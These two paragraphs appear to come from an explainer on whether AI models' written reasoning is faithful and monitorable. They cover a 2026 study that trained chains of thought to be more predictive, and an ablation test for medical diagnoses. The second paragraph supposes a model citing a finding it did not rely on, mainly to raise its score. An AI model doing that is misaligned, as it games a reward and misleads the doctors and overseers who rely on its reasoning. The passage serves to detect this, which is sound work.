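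Training can also make a model's written reasoning more informative when it is designed to. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded chains of thought that help an observer predict what the model will do. After training on programming tasks, the reasoning more often described the strategy that the finished program used. An ordinary PRM doesn't reward this, because it scores whether a step is correct, not whether the model relied on it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) described the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled".

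A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A mathematical proof is valid no matter how its author found it, and a doctor can check a cited kidney test against the record whether or not the model relied on it. But medical reasoning rarely proves its conclusion, so the doctor also needs to know how much weight the model gave each finding. One way to test this is to remove a finding from the record and run the model again. If it gives the same diagnosis with the same confidence, it may have cited the finding mainly to raise its score.
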